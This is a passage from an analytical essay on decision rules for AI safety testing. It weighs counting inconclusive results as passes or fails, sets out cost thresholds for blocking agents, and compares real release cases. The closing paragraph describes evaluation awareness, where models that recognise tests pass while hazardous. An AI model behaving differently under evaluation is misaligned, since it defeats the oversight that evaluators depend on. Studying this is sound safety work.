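The 233 agents on hold are the ones whose fate depends on how the developer counts inconclusive results. Blocking them all prevents 14 misses and wrongly blocks 219 safe agents, which is about 15 wrongful blocks for each miss prevented. Counting inconclusive results as fails is therefore better than counting them as passes once a miss costs more than about 15 times as much as a wrongful block. In general, the break-even point is

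C = (1 − p)/p × (loss of specificity)/(gain in sensitivity)

where p is the prior probability that the agent is hazardous and C is the cost of a miss, measured in wrongful blocks. Here C is 9 × 24.3/14.4, or about 15. With a prior of 5% it would be 32, and with a prior of 30% it would be 4.

The same method shows which rule is cheapest at each cost, for a prior of 10%:

| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Cheapest policy |
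|---|---|
| Less than 0.8 | Clear every agent without testing |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Block only if two of three fail |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | Count inconclusive as pass |
| 2.8 to 129 | Retest once, then count as fail |
| 129 to 153 | Count inconclusive as fail |
| More than 153 | Block every agent without testing |

This leaves out the worst-verdict rule, whose losses depend on the follow-up, and it ignores the cost of the tests. The vote has a narrow range because an agent with one fail and two passes has only a 37% chance of being hazardous. That range is irrelevant to most safety decisions, since few people would consider a dangerous release about as bad as a wrongful block. Retesting has a very wide range, but only if the second attempt is independent of the first. If retests never helped, that row would disappear, and the dividing line between counting inconclusive results as passes and counting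 them as fails would be at 15.

The first and last rows apply an idea from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them, where the result can change the decision.

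For an agent, blocking takes the place of treatment. Suppose the developer retests once and a miss is 15 times as bad as a wrongful block. The thresholds are then 1.3% and 52%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, they are 0.2% and 14%, so a developer who thinks an agent has a 20% chance of being hazardous should block it without testing. Testing could justify a release only if the developer had a better test or a safer agent.

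Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that this approach treats every test as having two possible results and a fixed accuracy. Many tests give more than two results, and the best cutoff then depends on the prior. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. Among the agents on hold, for example, if each configuration is equally likely to be the hazardous one, an agent with one inconclusive result and two passes has a 5.7% chance of being hazardous. The chance is 10.2% with two inconclusive results and a pass, and 14.3% with three inconclusive results. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should clear the agents with one inconclusive result and block those with two or three, which none of the six rules does.

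The harm from each kind of error can also change over time. Humphry and colleagues suggest requiring more positive animals to classify a herd as infected at the start of an eradication programme and fewer towards the end. By then, most herds have no immunity, so one missed herd can restart the epidemic. This can justify the lower threshold even though a positive result is less reliable when the disease is rare. A developer could likewise need a stricter rule for an agent that millions of people will use than for an early trial with 50 people.

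A test's measured accuracy also depends on which subjects are assumed to be ill. Some herds had intermediate levels of antibodies, and nobody knew whether they had the virus. Under the Dutch rule, the test had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.9% if all these herds were counted as infected, and 100% and 90% if they were counted as uninfected. The test results were the same in both cases. Anyone trying to replace the invented 80% and 85% with real figures would have the same problem with models close to the danger threshold.

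### The configuration nobody tested

Now put back the fourth configuration, the fine-tune with the adapter, and suppose that a hazard is equally likely to be in any of the four. The worst-verdict rule then gives very different results depending on how the developer treats the missing test:

| Fourth configuration | Hazardous: cleared | On hold | Blocked | Safe: cleared | On hold | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
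| Left at "none" | 18.1% | 16.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% | 24.3% | 14.3% |
| Recorded as inconclusive | 0% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Tested like the others | 3.1% | 14.1% | 82.9% | 52.2% | 29.3% | 18.5% |

Leaving the untested fourth configuration at "none" clears five times as many hazardous agents as the rule did with three configurations. Most of these agents have the hazard in that fourth configuration. Recording it as inconclusive prevents this, but then no agent can pass until someone tests it or stops the agent from loading it.

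The example agent's own results are a pass for the base model and an inconclusive result for the fine-tune. Suppose that the base model with the adapter passed too. If the chance that the agent was hazardous was 10% before the tests, it is now 6.8%. The fine-tune accounts for 3.9 points of that, the untested configuration for 2.6, and the two that passed for 0.3. The developer has two obvious ways to reduce it:

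| Action | Remaining chance of a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Stop the agent from loading the adapter on the fine-tune | 4.2% |
| Retest the fine-tune and get a pass | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.6% |

Neither is enough by itself if the developer wants the risk below 1%. More tests of the fine-tune can't bring the total risk below about 3%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the untested configuration.

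The assumption of at most one hazard is weakest here. A hazard in the fine-tune would probably remain with the adapter loaded, so a pass for the fine-tune should also be some evidence that the combination is safe. But the combination may need a higher prior probability of a hazard than the rest, because the fine-tune and the adapter could together create a hazard that neither has alone.

### Where the earlier cases agree and differ

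The organisations in the earlier cases effectively chose different rules:

| Case | What the results covered | What happened when they were unclear | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans | Different segments of one patient's arteries | The patient may need another examination | Worst verdict |
| HIV testing | One person, several tests | A retest after 14 days, then a negative status | Retest once, then count as pass |
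| 520 harmful requests | One model, many trials | More trials | Worst verdict |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra | One model at a time, several tests | Stronger safeguards and more tests | Count as fail |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One model, mostly saturated tests of autonomy | A pass based on other evidence | Drop |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model and a reference model | Up to six months to replace a reference that loses its status | Count as pass for a limited time |
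| Fine-tunes and adapters | Different models from one base | A new test for each version | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | Weights, classifiers and a fallback model | Release while an outside test of the safeguards continued | Count as pass |

The six rules agree more than the last column suggests. When results covered different things, a pass for one never cancelled a fail for another. For example, a radiologist who sees one narrowed segment doesn't average it with 17 clear ones. One result overruled another only when both concerned the same subject. In HIV testing, a negative second test and a negative repeat of the first test together outweigh the original positive. Fable is only an apparent exception. The bare weights would fail, but users can reach them only through the classifiers, and that configuration is a different subject from the weights.

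HIV clinics and OpenAI made opposite choices about results that stayed unclear, and the cost formula can justify both. Someone whose HIV status is inconclusive twice may have less than a 1% chance of infection, and a wrong diagnosis means lifelong treatment. OpenAI had much stronger grounds for suspicion about Astra, and it responded with safeguards and a partial pause, which are less drastic than a block. In the example, blocking every agent on hold is worthwhile once a miss does 15 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If safeguards worked perfectly and did a tenth as much harm as a block, applying them to every agent on hold would be worthwhile at 1.5 times.

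Dropping the saturated tests of Opus 4.6 is easier to justify than dropping results in the example, because the high scores were almost no evidence either way. But without those tests, Anthropic's verdict depended mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised.

The cases also suggest that the invented figures give a pass too much weight. A pass divides the odds of a hazard by 17 in the example, but a perfect score on the test with 520 harmful requests divided them by only 1.3. Kaur shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, but only above a certain harm rate. That rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and current benchmarks have far too few prompts to bring it down to the level of rare catastrophic harms.

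Evaluation awareness can weaken a pass as well. If a model often recognises the test, the test might catch only 19% of hazardous configurations and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. Blocking on any fail would then stop 27% of hazardous agents and 14% of safe ones. The other 73% of hazardous agents would pass every test, with no inconclusive results.
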